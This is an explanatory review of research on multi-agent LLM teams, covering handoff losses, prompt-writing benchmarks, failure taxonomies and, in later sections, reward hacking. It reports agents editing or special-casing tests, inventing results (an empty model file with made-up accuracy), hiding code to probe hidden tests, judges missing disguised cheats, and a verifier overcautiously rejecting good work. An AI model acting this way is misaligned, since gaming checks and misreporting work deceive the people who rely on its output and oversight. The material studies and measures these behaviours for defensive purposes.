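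The same method fails on a much shorter puzzle. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested it on Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of n pieces swap sides in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. As before, each agent received the strategy and the complete board, and an answer needed a lead of three votes. With o4-mini, the method solved 76 percent of puzzles with n = 11, 16 percent with n = 12 and none with n = 13, which takes 195 moves.

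Most of those moves were easy, but on a few of them, o4-mini was wrong more than half the time, usually because it dropped one piece from a long row of identical ones. Voting makes such an error more likely, since most of the votes are for the wrong board. The next agent has no history, so it can't tell that a piece is missing. On the Towers of Hanoi, by contrast, the errors were rare and spread out. When Meyerson and colleagues ran 10,000 sampled steps twice, no step was wrong both times.

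Pushkin and Abbé responded by giving the agents slightly more to do. Where the one-step answers disagreed, the language model predicted eight moves ahead from both the current and the previous board, and the program took a vote among the predictions that fitted the moves already made. This solved 76 percent of the puzzles with n = 13, but used about 7.0 million tokens per solution instead of 1.5 million. Numbering the pieces might have fixed the problem with fewer tokens. The researchers suggest it but didn't try it.

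### When the state doesn't fit in a note

A refund case has no equivalent of the disk positions. The order, the amount and the result of the fraud check are easy to list, but the customer may also have mentioned that the kettle was a gift, or accepted a replacement and then changed her mind. The Identify agent can't tell which of these details will matter two steps later. So h depends on what later steps turn out to need, whereas in the theory it is a fixed property of the notes.

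Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* by comparing two systems with the same subtasks, subtask order and role instructions. The first kept the full history in view, while the second gave each agent a fresh context and a note. The table shows how many percentage points the second system scored above or below the first on four of their six measures.

| Task | What the next agent needs | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-27B |
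|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, household chores | where an object is | +19.4 | +15.7 | +2.3 |
| WebShop, online shopping | product details and earlier searches | +8.0 | +8.6 | −0.3 |
| TravelPlanner, strict constraints | the whole itinerary | +1.7 | +16.1 | −23.3 |
| WorkBench, office work | exact record numbers, times and addresses | −0.5 | −8.6 | −1.4 |

Notes helped all three language models when the next agent needed only one location and hurt all three when it needed exact details from several records. On tasks between these extremes, notes helped the two weaker models and hurt the strongest, by a negligible amount in WebShop and by 23 points in TravelPlanner. Yu and colleagues explain this with a formula in which the gain from a note equals the context it removes minus β times the relevant information it loses. In the formula, β is larger for stronger models, which can find what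 they need in a long history and so gain less from a short one. They didn't measure β, and they judged how much information each task's notes had to include from the structure of the task.

The paper's own check of this explanation found small effects. Removing the object's location from the notes in ALFWorld lowered success by only 1.5 points for the two weaker models and 5.2 points for the strongest. The next agent could probably search for the object again. A refund agent can likewise look up an order number missing from the note, but it can't look up a promise that a colleague made in a conversation it has never seen.

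The third design in the comparison is an ordinary single agent that works without subtasks. With Qwen3.5-27B, it completed 90.3 percent of the ALFWorld chores, slightly more than the team's 89.5 percent. When Yu and colleagues gave that agent the team's subtask instructions but kept one shared context, its success rate fell to 70.9 percent. In this case, dividing the work lowered the success rate, and adding fresh contexts only brought it back to about the single agent's original level.

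A poor handoff can also waste effort without causing failure, and h doesn't measure that waste. *Handoff Debt* (2026) examines coding agents that take over unfinished work. The files contain the complete state of the program, but not what the previous agent tested or observed, so a successor without a note has to find that out again. In repeated runs with one language model, notes and transcripts reduced the successor's median number of actions by 43 to 59 percent. The share of tasks solved rose less, and less consistently. If the refund shop counted only how many cases succeeded, it might conclude that its notes hardly matter, even if each agent spent half its time repeating the previous agent's work.

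## What do narrowly instructed agents fail to learn from one another?

Anchan and Sen's theory represents everything a handoff loses with a single number, h, which combines several different losses. An agent may lack a fact because nobody put it in the agent's prompt, because software cut it before it reached the agent, or because another agent never mentioned it. An agent may also have every fact it needs and still work against the team if its instructions give it an aim of its own.

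### Deciding who needs to know what

Narrow prompts work only if whoever writes them knows what each agent needs, and the writer is now often another model. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 33 commercial models write such prompts. Each of its 110 scenarios describes a team of two to six agents, such as a dispatcher, a coder and a reviewer, and supplies 7 to 13 pieces of information in random order. The model must give each agent exactly the information it needs. One piece in every scenario is a distractor, such as a tip on formatting prompts, that may help the model writing the prompts but is of no use to the agents.

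The models did two tasks with the same material. In the first, they only listed which pieces of the material each role should get. In the second, they wrote the prompts, and a program searched each prompt for phrases that distinguish one piece from the others. The program's results matched human labels in 712 of 716 samples. A response passes only if every role gets everything it needs and nothing else.

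The models passed 17.2 percent of the time on average. GPT-5.5 did best with 62.0 percent, followed by GPT-5.6 Terra with 42.7 percent. Claude Opus 4.8, a strong programming model, passed 13.9 percent of the time. Some models could list who needed what but didn't write the prompts accordingly. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, passed 35 percent of the listing tasks and 16 percent of the writing tasks. GPT-5.5 did better at writing, passing 69 percent of the writing tasks and 56 percent of the listing tasks.

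Sun and colleagues describe five kinds of failure:

- *Useless information.* The model passes the distractor on to agents that have no use for it.
- *Information meant for another role.* In a software team, the reviewer may hold private tests that the coder shouldn't see. If the model puts them in the coder's prompt, the coder can write a program that passes those tests without solving the problem.
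- *Confused ownership.* In one arrangement, some agents write a plan file and others a solution file. Models sent instructions about one file to the agents responsible for the other.
- *Missing shared background.* Depending on the arrangement, models left the background out of 12 to 39 percent of the prompts for agents that produce work and 17 to 45 percent of those for reviewers, although all of them needed it.
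- *Instructions that can't work.* A model may put the instruction to read a file inside that file. It may also forbid something that the agent would never have thought of doing.

The missing background matters most for the refund shop because its four standing rules, like that background, apply to every role but are not any role's main task. A model that writes the Reply prompt may therefore well leave out the rule on card numbers.

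The strict score does not distinguish harmless extras from harmful ones. In the listing task, GPT-5.5 put 49 pieces in the wrong place per 100 responses, only two of them distractors. Claude Fable 5 misplaced about 40, but 38 were distractors. Fable 5 therefore leaked much less information belonging to another role, even though its overall pass rate was half of GPT-5.5's. A shop worried about card numbers should check these separate counts before choosing a model by rank.

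More thinking didn't reliably help. When Sun and colleagues asked three small models to first note what each agent needed and why, none passed scenarios more often. On a subset of 30 scenarios, GPT-5.5 passed 63 percent at medium reasoning effort and 53 percent at both low and high effort, a difference of three scenarios.

The benchmark scores prompts, not the work agents do with them, so the damage from a missing or extra piece remains unknown. The researchers also assumed in the answer key that narrow prompts are right, so a reviewer's prompt that includes the coder's instructions fails even if seeing them would improve the reviewer's work. They wrote the key themselves and didn't measure whether outsiders would agree with it.

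### Losses during the run

Agents with good prompts may still not receive the information they need once they start working. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, measured the information lost in an agent that diagnoses faults in computer systems from recordings of operating system activity. The agent splits each investigation among several workers, whose findings go to a final stage that writes the diagnosis. Information has to cross five boundaries on the way to that diagnosis.

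| Boundary | How information is lost | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| From the tool to the model | the harness cuts long results | 3,827 of 11,189 results cut (34%) |
| From reading to acting | a worker runs out of steps | 51% of 554 workers stopped at the limit |
| From acting to remembering | the harness drops older history | keeping more raised one run from 303,000 to 545,000 tokens |
| From one worker to the next stage | the worker hands on nothing | 98 of 554 workers (18%) |
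| From one run to the next | the system saves nothing | not measured, because the researchers wanted independent runs |

At the first boundary, the harness kept the beginning of each long result and deleted the rest, so what survived depended on its position in the text. One list reached the model in 99.3 percent of 742 calls, while another list in the same results reached it in 4.7 percent. The context had plenty of room, since the largest prompt in 720 runs filled less than 6 percent of it. A fresh context would not have helped, because the harness deleted the data before it reached any context.

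Suppose the shop's Identify agent looks up a regular customer's orders, and the harness cuts off the list just before the kettle order. The agent truthfully reports that it found no kettle order. The Decide agent sees only that report, so it has no reason to doubt it.

The second limit leaves work undone, and the third forces a choice between losing history and resending it. The fourth limit is the handoff. Workers could choose whether to record their findings, and the final stage treated a missing record as "nothing found". A refund agent could make the same mistake if the previous agent's note doesn't mention fraud. The previous agent may have checked and found nothing suspicious, run out of steps before checking, or found something and not written it down.

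These counts don't show how often losing information changed a diagnosis. Sehgal and colleagues tested this for the first boundary by repairing the harness and then putting the faulty cut back. In each condition, the agent made three attempts at each of five recordings. It named the right culprit in 14 of 15 runs with the repaired harness and in all 15 with the faulty one. But with the faulty cut, the agent made up for the missing data by looking elsewhere, which raised the median number of tool calls from 53 to 68 and the number of computations from 18 to 32. The number of findings stayed at 11.

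It could do so because the culprit was the busiest process in the recording and appeared in many other results. On a recording from a larger system, where the culprit was inconspicuous, the agent succeeded in three of six runs with the repaired harness and none of five with the faulty one. This fits the explanation, but a difference this large could easily arise by chance in so few runs. The study covers only one harness, one model and one kind of task, but two of the seven agent frameworks that the researchers inspected also shortened tool results by position, without regard to their structure.

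### How much of team failure is a failure to communicate?

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, a classification of team failures that much later work uses. Six experts read 150 transcripts from five multi-agent systems without a fixed list of categories, and each spent more than 20 hours on them. Three annotators then labelled 15 transcripts over three rounds, discussing disagreements and revising the definitions after each round. Their agreement, corrected for chance, reached 0.88.

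OpenAI's o1 model then labelled 1,642 transcripts from seven systems. On transcripts set aside for testing, it found 77 percent of the failures the experts had marked, and 83 percent of its labels matched theirs. The 14 kinds of failure fall into three categories. Each category's total here is the sum of the published shares for the failures in it.

| Category | Share | Kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|
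| System design | 44% | repeating steps (15.7%), not noticing that the task is finished (12.4%), disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%), losing earlier conversation (2.8%), disobeying a role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), wandering off the task (7.4%), assuming instead of asking (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
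| Checking | 24% | checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

The clearest case of one agent failing to learn from another is when the other has information it needs but doesn't share it. In one transcript, an agent that worked with a phone app knew the required username format but didn't tell the supervising agent. The supervisor didn't ask, and the login failed repeatedly.

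Poor communication is less common in the detailed figures than the category names suggest. Withholding information, ignoring other agents' input, acting on assumptions and losing earlier conversation together make up about 12 percent of the failures. The most common failure under "misalignment" is an agent acting against its own reasoning, which can also happen when an agent works alone. Most failures under "system design" are agents repeating steps or not recognizing when to stop, and only about 13 percent of all failures involve an agent disobeying the task or its role. Cemri and colleagues also warn that the same symptom, such as a missing fact, can have different causes.

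The shares also don't show how much splitting the work hurts performance. The transcripts include no matching single-agent runs, and most of the models are from 2024 or early 2025. *ToMAS*, a benchmark built on the classification, interprets it as evidence that most failures come from specification and coordination rather than weak models. The data don't establish this, since a stronger model might also repeat fewer steps and notice when it has finished.

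### What later studies found

In a December 2025 post, Cemri, Pan and colleagues, working with IBM, applied the same categories to ITBench, a test of IT operations. Runs by Gemini 3 Flash averaged 2.6 kinds of failure, and runs by GPT-OSS-120B averaged 5.3. Incorrect checking, such as an agent wrongly declaring success, was nearly universal, and agents still often misjudged when to stop. The team recommends that a program decide when a task is over, based on evidence from tools.

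Two other papers give reasons for caution about the categories. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that language models acting as judges may disagree about the detailed cause of a failure even when given the same material and definitions. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) matched three failures of forecasting teams to the classification, but one fitted no single entry well. In that failure, the later agents in the fixed pipeline made a confident forecast without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

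*MASLab* (2025) points to a more mundane cause of failure. In one system running on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, wrongly formatted output caused more than half of the errors on two of three tests. The researchers picked this case because it was an outlier, but it shows that formatting errors can make a team fail before misunderstandings between agents can arise.

The strongest evidence from current models comes from *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026), which covers more than 2,500 runs with models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent had its own documents and tools, and had to message the other agents to learn what they had. Whether it did so depended mostly on the wording of the task. If the task named the agent that held a missing document, the first agent asked for it. Otherwise it often worked around the missing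 document, even though it could look up the other agents in a directory.

In one legal case, the lead agent reported that it hadn't reviewed an expert's report because nobody had provided it. A colleague had the report, but the lead agent had never asked for it. When agents delegated parts of a task, they often changed its limits, for example by dropping a price ceiling or an approval requirement. A fact could come up in conversation but be missing from both agents' final records. The researchers found no case in which an agent checked a colleague's factual claim against a source.

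These agents represented different people or companies, sometimes with opposing interests, so they had more reason to keep information private than four refund agents in one shop would. But agents also failed to ask in the legal cases, where they all had the same goal. A narrow prompt creates the same conditions inside one company if it doesn't tell the agent what information the other agents have.

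### When a role's aim replaces the task's aim

An agent can receive every message and still harm the team's result. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a team that answers questions by searching. A planner divides the question, two searchers look for evidence, a verifier checks their findings, and a summariser writes the answer. The searchers deliver a good answer, but the verifier repeatedly rejects it because it gives too much weight to its own goal of accepting only answers beyond doubt. The searchers keep revising, and a run that had succeeded may end in failure.

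This is a form of goal drift that doesn't require a long history. In the earlier experiments, an agent drifted toward a temporary subgoal after spending many steps on it, whereas here the subgoal is the agent's job from its first step. A fresh context can't remove that subgoal, and a narrower prompt may make the drift worse by cutting the text that explains what the job is for. The team can therefore drift even when each agent follows its own instructions perfectly.

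If the shop tells Decide only to approve claims that are beyond doubt, the agent may ask the owner of the cracked kettle for a photograph, then another, then a statement from the courier. None of these requests breaks a rule, but the customer may give up on an honest claim that the shop wanted to settle under its policy.

To counter such drift, Shen and colleagues added a supervisor, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that reads the overall task and the handoffs. It can let a handoff pass, attach advice to it or send the work back. They scored the team's answers to seven sets of questions from 0 to 100, based on word overlap with the correct answers.

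| Supervisor | Average score | Agent turns per question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 9.2 |
| Untrained, at every handoff | 35.3 | 24.1 |
| Trained, at every handoff | 47.8 | 11.9 |

The untrained supervisor made the team perform worse even though it knew the overall goal. The jump in turns suggests that it sent too much work back, much like the verifier it was meant to correct. Once trained on the outcomes of its interventions, the supervisor improved the team's performance instead. The improvement came from questions that require several facts. The score rose from 38.8 to 56.9 on one set of these questions, but fell by about 3 points on two of the three sets that require only one fact.

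The team's agents ran on a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024, so stronger models may drift less or supervise better without training. Shen and colleagues also don't count how often the verifier's role caused a failure, and the supervisor may have helped by correcting other mistakes.

### Two correct steps and a wrong refund

Suppose the kettle cost €40. The customer used a €10 promotional voucher from the shop and paid the other €30 by card. The shop has a rule that no customer may get back more money than she paid. When the developer divides the work, this rule ends up in no agent's prompt, because it concerns both the size of the refund and how the customer paid.

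Decide has a rule that goods that arrived broken qualify for a refund of their full price. It checks the claim, runs the fraud check, and writes "approved: €40". Pay is instructed to send the approved amount, and only to the card used for the order. It sends €40 to that card.

The customer has paid €30 and received €40. Decide had the price but no reason to check the payment method, while Pay could see the card but had no reason to question the amount. Each agent would score perfectly if tested against its own rules, and the decisive error would be hard to assign to either. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) makes the general point that accidents can come from interactions between components that all work as designed, so checking each component can't replace checking the whole.

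A single agent with the full prompt might also overlook the voucher, but it would have the rule, the price and the payment record in one context. The four agents can apply the rule only if someone arranges for one of them to receive all three.

### Four ways to pass on more

Four common remedies each supply a different part of what was missing.

| Remedy | What it adds in the voucher case | What can still go wrong |
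|---|---|---|
| A record that all agents share | Pay can see the price, the voucher and the card payment | no agent has a reason to compare them |
| A note with required fields | the amount paid by card always reaches Pay | the designer must know beforehand that it will matter |
| Standing instructions copied to all | every agent knows the rule | Decide may not know what the customer paid |
| The overall purpose in every prompt | an agent has a reason to question the amount | the agent may ignore the purpose or misjudge what serves it |

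Shared records are useful when nobody can predict what a later agent will need. Cadet and colleagues compared puzzle workflows and found that those with a shared document scored higher but also cost more. *Spec Kit Agents* (Taghavi and Bhavani, 2026) tested written records on 32 programming tasks. In one design, the agent went straight to the code, and in the other it first wrote a specification, a plan and a task list. Another model rated the design with documents only slightly higher, at 3.51 out of 5 compared with 3.46, and that design also had more than twice as much time.

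A record can be consistent and still be wrong, for example if the plan refers to a file that doesn't exist. When Taghavi and Bhavani added checks of the code before and after each stage, the rating rose from 3.51 to 3.66. But in a blind comparison of six tasks, human reviewers preferred the version without the extra checks 19 times and the version with them 8 times, with 33 ties. The same agent wrote the documents and the code, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well such records inform a different agent.

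Sharing everything also loses some of the benefits of splitting the task. Each agent has more to read, and an error in the shared record reaches all of them. Some information must stay with one role, such as the private tests in the software team or the card number in the refund case.

*Notes with required fields* address the problem of workers that don't report, as in the fault-finding system. If the note must contain "fraud check: passed, failed or not run", an empty field no longer looks like a pass, and a program can refuse the handoff until the agent fills it in. Sehgal and colleagues made the handoff automatic in their repaired harness, so workers no longer have to decide to report. The weakness is that designers must know in advance what later steps will need. The notes in the ledger experiment worked because the designers knew exactly which transactions later steps could refer to.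 A field for other remarks by the customer helps, but only if the agent recognises a remark worth keeping.

A program should copy *standing instructions* word for word to each agent. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that a model writing the prompts will often leave out what every agent needs, and the agents studied by Shekkizhar and colleagues dropped limits when they delegated work. Copying four rules adds only a little to each agent's instructions, but the load grows with every rule, so copying suits rules that bind several steps and not the whole procedure. In the voucher case, the agent also needs the facts to apply the rule. Pay can stop the transfer if it receives the rule and looks up the card payment, but Decide would still approve €40 if it had the rule and saw only the price.

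*Stating the overall purpose* is the easiest remedy but has the least direct evidence. One sentence could tell every refund agent that the customer should get back what she paid. That might make Pay question the €40, and it might stop Decide from demanding endless proof. But knowing the goal doesn't by itself tell an agent how much weight its own role deserves. The verifier in the search team reviewed answers against the original question and still rejected good work. The untrained supervisor also had the overall task in view.

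There is somewhat better evidence for adding one final check against the overall purpose. When Cemri and colleagues added a step to ChatDev that compared the finished program with the overall objective, task success improved by 15.6 percent. Clarifying the agents' roles so that the simulated chief executive had the final say improved it by 9.4 percent. Both results come from one system on a small set of programming tasks, and most tasks still failed.

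No experiment has compared the four remedies on the same team, so the shop has to choose a remedy for each kind of loss. It can have a program copy the standing rules into every prompt and require a field for the outcome of each check. For the voucher, both amounts are in the shop's database, so the refund tool can compare them and block any refund larger than what the customer paid, without a better note or a wiser agent.

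## Do narrow instructions reduce shortcut-taking?

Requiring a field for the fraud check result only guarantees that an agent fills it in. The Decide agent can write "passed" without running the check, and the Pay agent will then send the money. Narrow instructions may change how often agents take such shortcuts, but the effect probably differs by type of shortcut.

The refund agent *skips a step* if it goes straight from checking the thirty-day limit to issuing the payment. It *claims completion early* if it closes the case before writing to the customer. It *invents a result* if it reports a fraud score that no tool returned. It *games a check* if it writes "passed" only because the program won't accept the handoff without it.

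Developers have three reasons to hope that narrow instructions reduce shortcut-taking. They can check a small step more easily than a whole task, an agent can't tailor its work to a check it can't see, and a separate reviewer has no earlier reasoning of its own to defend. But an agent that sees little besides its step and the check on that step may start aiming only to pass the check. If it doesn't know what the step is for, it also can't tell when an answer that passes is useless.

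Schabert and Peters came closest to directly testing whether narrow instructions reduce shortcut-taking, but part of the drop they found in unsupported answers came from a server that withheld the next step. Other experiments, mostly in programming, each address one reason narrow instructions might help.

### Tests that only a cheat can pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* to measure how often agents cheat on programming tasks. They altered the tests so that no program could pass them and still follow the written specification. In the one-off version, one test expects a wrong value. In the conflicting version, two tests expect different results for the same input. An agent that passes must have taken a shortcut, such as editing the tests or writing code that recognises the tested input and returns whatever the test expects (special-casing).

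The benchmark contains 103 short problems and about 350 repairs to real software projects, each in both versions. GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the one-off repairs but 2.9 percent of the one-off short problems, although its instructions discouraged cheating in both. The repair figures are approximate. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which reuses the benchmark, leaves out about a sixth of the repair tasks because the alterations had broken the test files.

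Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, which supports the idea that agents can't game a check they can't see. But the agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks, probably because they had used the tests to work out what the code should do. When agents could read the tests but not edit them, they solved as many tasks as before. Read-only access worked especially well for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but agents could still write code that special-cased the tests.

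A developer can hide a check from an agent without narrowing its instructions. For example, the shop could give one agent all twenty rules and run the final check in a separate program. A team can lose the benefit of hiding the check if the model writing the prompts gives the coder the reviewer's private tests, as Sun and colleagues observed.

The wording of the instructions mattered as much as access to the tests. On short problems with conflicting tests, GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85 percent of the time when instructed to implement the specification and not to modify the tests. With a longer prompt that included instructions to stop if a test contradicted the specification, explain the fault, and not write code to fit the faulty test, GPT-5 cheated 1 percent of the time and o3 33 percent. On repair tasks with conflicting tests, stricter wording reduced cheating much less, from 66 to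 54 percent for GPT-5 and from 55 to 50 percent for Opus 4.1.

These results suggest that cutting a prompt to the bare task is risky. The added sentences told the agent what to do when it couldn't do the step properly, but a developer could easily mistake them for padding.

Agents also cheat less when they have an honest way to fail. When Zhong and colleagues let them stop and flag a repair with conflicting requirements for a human, GPT-5's cheating fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, though performance on solvable tasks dropped slightly. Opus 4.1 improved much less. This is another reason for the refund shop's fraud-check field to allow "not run". If the fraud tool is down and the program accepts only "passed" or "failed", the Decide agent can only get stuck or invent a result.

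### One more sentence in the prompt

In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave the short problems to newer models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 90 one-off problems, Opus 5.5 on 5 of 90 and Haiku 5.5 on 2 of 60, always by special-casing. No model passed a conflicting problem. Ghosh then added one sentence at a time to Sonnet's system prompt and ran the model on the same 60 one-off problems.

| What the added sentence told the agent | Cheats in 60 problems |
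|---|---|
| Nothing (no sentence added) | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript to look for cheating | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not special-case tests | 1 |

Sonnet still solved 28 or 29 of the 30 solvable problems with each sentence, about as many as before, though 30 problems are too few to rule out a modest loss. It also didn't move its cheating out of sight. When Ghosh told it that the session was recorded but falsely described one tool as unrecorded, it cheated on 4 of 60 problems, never through that tool.

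Ghosh can't tell whether the added sentences worked by reminding the model of a norm or by making it expect to be caught. The plain prohibition, which mentions no observer, worked best. Under either explanation, adding an instruction reduced shortcuts, so a rule against them belongs among the standing instructions that a program copies into every narrow prompt.

A fresh context would probably not have prevented many of these cheats. The three models cheated in 55 runs of Ghosh's first main study, and in half of those they had cheated by about the fourth turn. In 16 runs, the agent wrote the special case into its first version of the program, before running any tests. Cheating also did not follow an unusually long series of failed tests. The agents apparently read the tests, saw the impossible one and wrote code to satisfy it. An agent's history may matter more on longer tasks. On ImpossibleBench's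 conflicting repairs, letting agents resubmit after a failure raised the average cheating rate from 33 to 38 percent.

### Long chains and invented results

Agents also take shortcuts when an honest solution exists. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on tasks such as analysing logs and processing data. Some tasks formed chains of up to seven steps, each needing files from the one before. The most common kind of shortcut, at 31 percent, was skipping required work, often by inventing the files it should have produced.

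In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to prepare data, train a small model and report its accuracy. It read the checking script and noticed that the script never opened the model file. It then submitted an empty file with made-up accuracy figures.

Shortcuts were rare in chains of one or two steps and rose sharply at five. Thaman attributes the rise to the fifth step, which was the first whose result the agent couldn't check, because the grader used criteria or data that the agent couldn't see. An agent that received only the fifth step would have the same problem, so the rise isn't a clear reason to give each agent a short piece of the work. The size of the rise is also uncertain, since each model attempted only five chains of each length. The average rate of 8.1 percent at five steps is about five chains out of 65.

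If Thaman's explanation is right, hidden checks prevent an agent from tailoring its work to the test, but they also encourage it to invent something plausible, because it can't confirm that honest work will pass. Developers might do better to let the agent run some tests and hide the rest.

Thaman's harder versions of the same steps give better evidence that small steps reduce shortcuts. Honest solutions to the harder versions took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12, and every model took more shortcuts, with o3's rate rising from 11.8 to 19.6 percent. In ImpossibleBench, by contrast, agents cheated more on the impossible versions of easier repairs. Easy repairs may also be easier to cheat on, because the agent has less code to understand first. Making a step smaller may therefore help only if it makes honest work easier by more than it makes cheating easier.

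Thaman changed the environment without narrowing the prompt, and this reduced shortcuts by far more than any of these differences. The changes included stricter checks on each step and on the output, protection for the grading files, and less access to files the agent didn't need. The shortcut rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while the success rate hardly changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 percent.

### Thousands of files and few readers

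*StateGate* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that treat required steps as optional. It compares four designs on a long security audit, in which an agent has to decompile a program (turn it back into readable code) and then examine the resulting files.

| Design | Files decompiled | Files analysed |
|---|---|---|
| One long prompt | 6 | 6 |
| Workflow divided into stages | 0 | none |
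| Stages with gates between them | 25,232 | 19 |
| StateGate | 178 | 178 |

The third design shows how an agent can treat a local check as the goal. It forced the agent to produce decompiled files, and the agent produced 25,232 but analysed fewer than one in a thousand. Similarly, a refund shop that requires a saved copy of the customer's order history will get one, whether or not the Decide agent reads it.

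StateGate gives each stage to a separate agent that has only that stage's instructions and tools. A program looks for evidence in the saved files before it starts the next stage. Because the design makes all four of the usual changes at once, its result can't be credited to the narrow instructions.

StateGate's perfect score also depends on which files count towards the total. Its agents analysed every file they had decompiled, but so did the agent with one long prompt, which had decompiled only six. Huang and colleagues tested only one task, did not name the model and reported no repeated runs. Their results illustrate how agents leave work undone, but are too limited to show how reliably StateGate prevents it.

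### One feature at a time

Agents on coding projects that run for hours are known to claim completion too early. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of Anthropic's 2025 post of that name, lists three failures. Agents tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway. Later agents saw the existing progress and declared the whole project finished. Agents also marked features as complete without testing them end to end.

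Anthropic responded by having one agent turn the specification into a task list and a coding agent implement one feature at a time, then leave written notes for a successor with a fresh context. In a 2026 post about building whole applications, an Anthropic engineer explains that the fresh contexts were necessary because Claude Sonnet 4.5 hurried to finish as it approached what it took to be its context limit, and summarising the history within the same session didn't fix this.

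The engineer then built a system with three agents. A planner expanded a short request into a specification, a generator built the features, and an evaluator clicked through the running application to find faults. Before building each feature, the generator agreed with the evaluator on what would count as done. They set 27 criteria for one feature, a level editor for games.

A single agent, asked to build a video game maker, produced one whose games didn't respond to the player. The three agents produced a playable game at more than 20 times the cost. The planner had also expanded the one-sentence request into 16 features, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of working on one feature at a time.

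As newer models came out, the engineer removed parts of the system to see which ones still helped.

| Part | Why Anthropic added it | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh contexts | Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up work too early | dropped with Opus 4.5 |
| One feature at a time | agents lost coherence on large builds | dropped with Opus 4.6 |
| Evaluation after each feature | generators left bugs and overrated their work | moved to the end of the build with Opus 4.6 |
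| Planner | generators attempted too little | kept |

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the fresh contexts "dead weight" in Opus 4.5, because the model no longer had the habit they were meant to correct. Opus 4.6 worked coherently on a music program for more than two hours without dividing the build into features, but the evaluator still found a record button that didn't record and audio clips that users couldn't move. In this account, the evaluator remained useful after narrow assignments had stopped helping. The account rests on one engineer's impressions of a few builds, and which measures help may have changed again with newer Claude models.

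### Does a fresh reviewer catch more than self-review?

The same engineer found that agents confidently praised their own mediocre work. A separate evaluator was also lenient at first. It identified real faults, then produced reasons to approve the work anyway. Making the evaluator stricter took several rounds of prompt changes, but this was easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

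The usual explanation, given in UT Austin's course slides *Sequential subagents*, is that a reviewer that sees only the finished change didn't make the choices behind it, whereas for an agent reviewing its own work in the same conversation, "agreement is the easy continuation". The slides add that a second agent with the same story and job will find almost nothing new.

Neither UT Austin nor Anthropic measured whether a model finds more faults when it reviews work in a fresh context than when it reviews its own work in the original conversation. Both assume it does, which is plausible because a long history can strongly influence later steps. But Anthropic's evaluator also had a specially tuned prompt and tested the running application, so its usefulness may have little to do with its fresh context. To test this directly, researchers could give one model the same finished work, checklist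 and token budget twice, once in the old conversation and once in a new one, then count the faults found and the false alarms.

Ghosh's results allow a partial comparison between a separate judge and self-reports. A judge running on Sonnet 5.5 caught all 55 cheats. It also flagged 5 of 202 honest runs, though three of those had changed the code to fit a faulty test. When Ghosh asked the cheating agents for a final report in their own conversations, they admitted all 55 cheats. Sonnet and Opus had not mentioned any of their 52 before they were asked.

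For these cheats, using a separate judge had no advantage over asking the agent. But the cheats were deliberate and easy to describe, and the agent was asked to report anything the user should know. An agent may be far worse at finding mistakes it doesn't know it has made.

Separate judges catch a smaller share of cheats on larger tasks. Zhong and colleagues had Claude models read transcripts, and the models detected 86 to 89 percent of cheats on short problems but only 42 to 65 percent on larger repair tasks. One judge missed a cheat because it accepted Opus 4.1's claim that code contradicting the specification was there for "backward compatibility". UT Austin's advice to show the reviewer the change without the builder's explanation might have helped, but a reviewer without the tool log would miss a skipped fraud check.

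### When cheating decides the score

Cheating can also distort any comparison between designs. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

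| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond METR's reliable range |

The first and last estimates differ by a factor of more than 20, and METR doesn't consider any of the three robust. According to R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that GPT-5.6, a current model, sometimes fabricated research results.

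METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can influence how often a model cheats. Comparing narrow and full instructions means changing the prompts, so it may change how much the model cheats as well as how much honest work it does. Suppose a shop's pipeline passes 80 of 100 refund cases with the full prompt, ten of them with an invented fraud check, and 76 with narrow prompts, all honestly. The full prompt scores higher if the shop looks only at the refunds, but the narrow prompts score higher, 76 to 70, if it also reads the tool logs and discounts the cases with invented checks.
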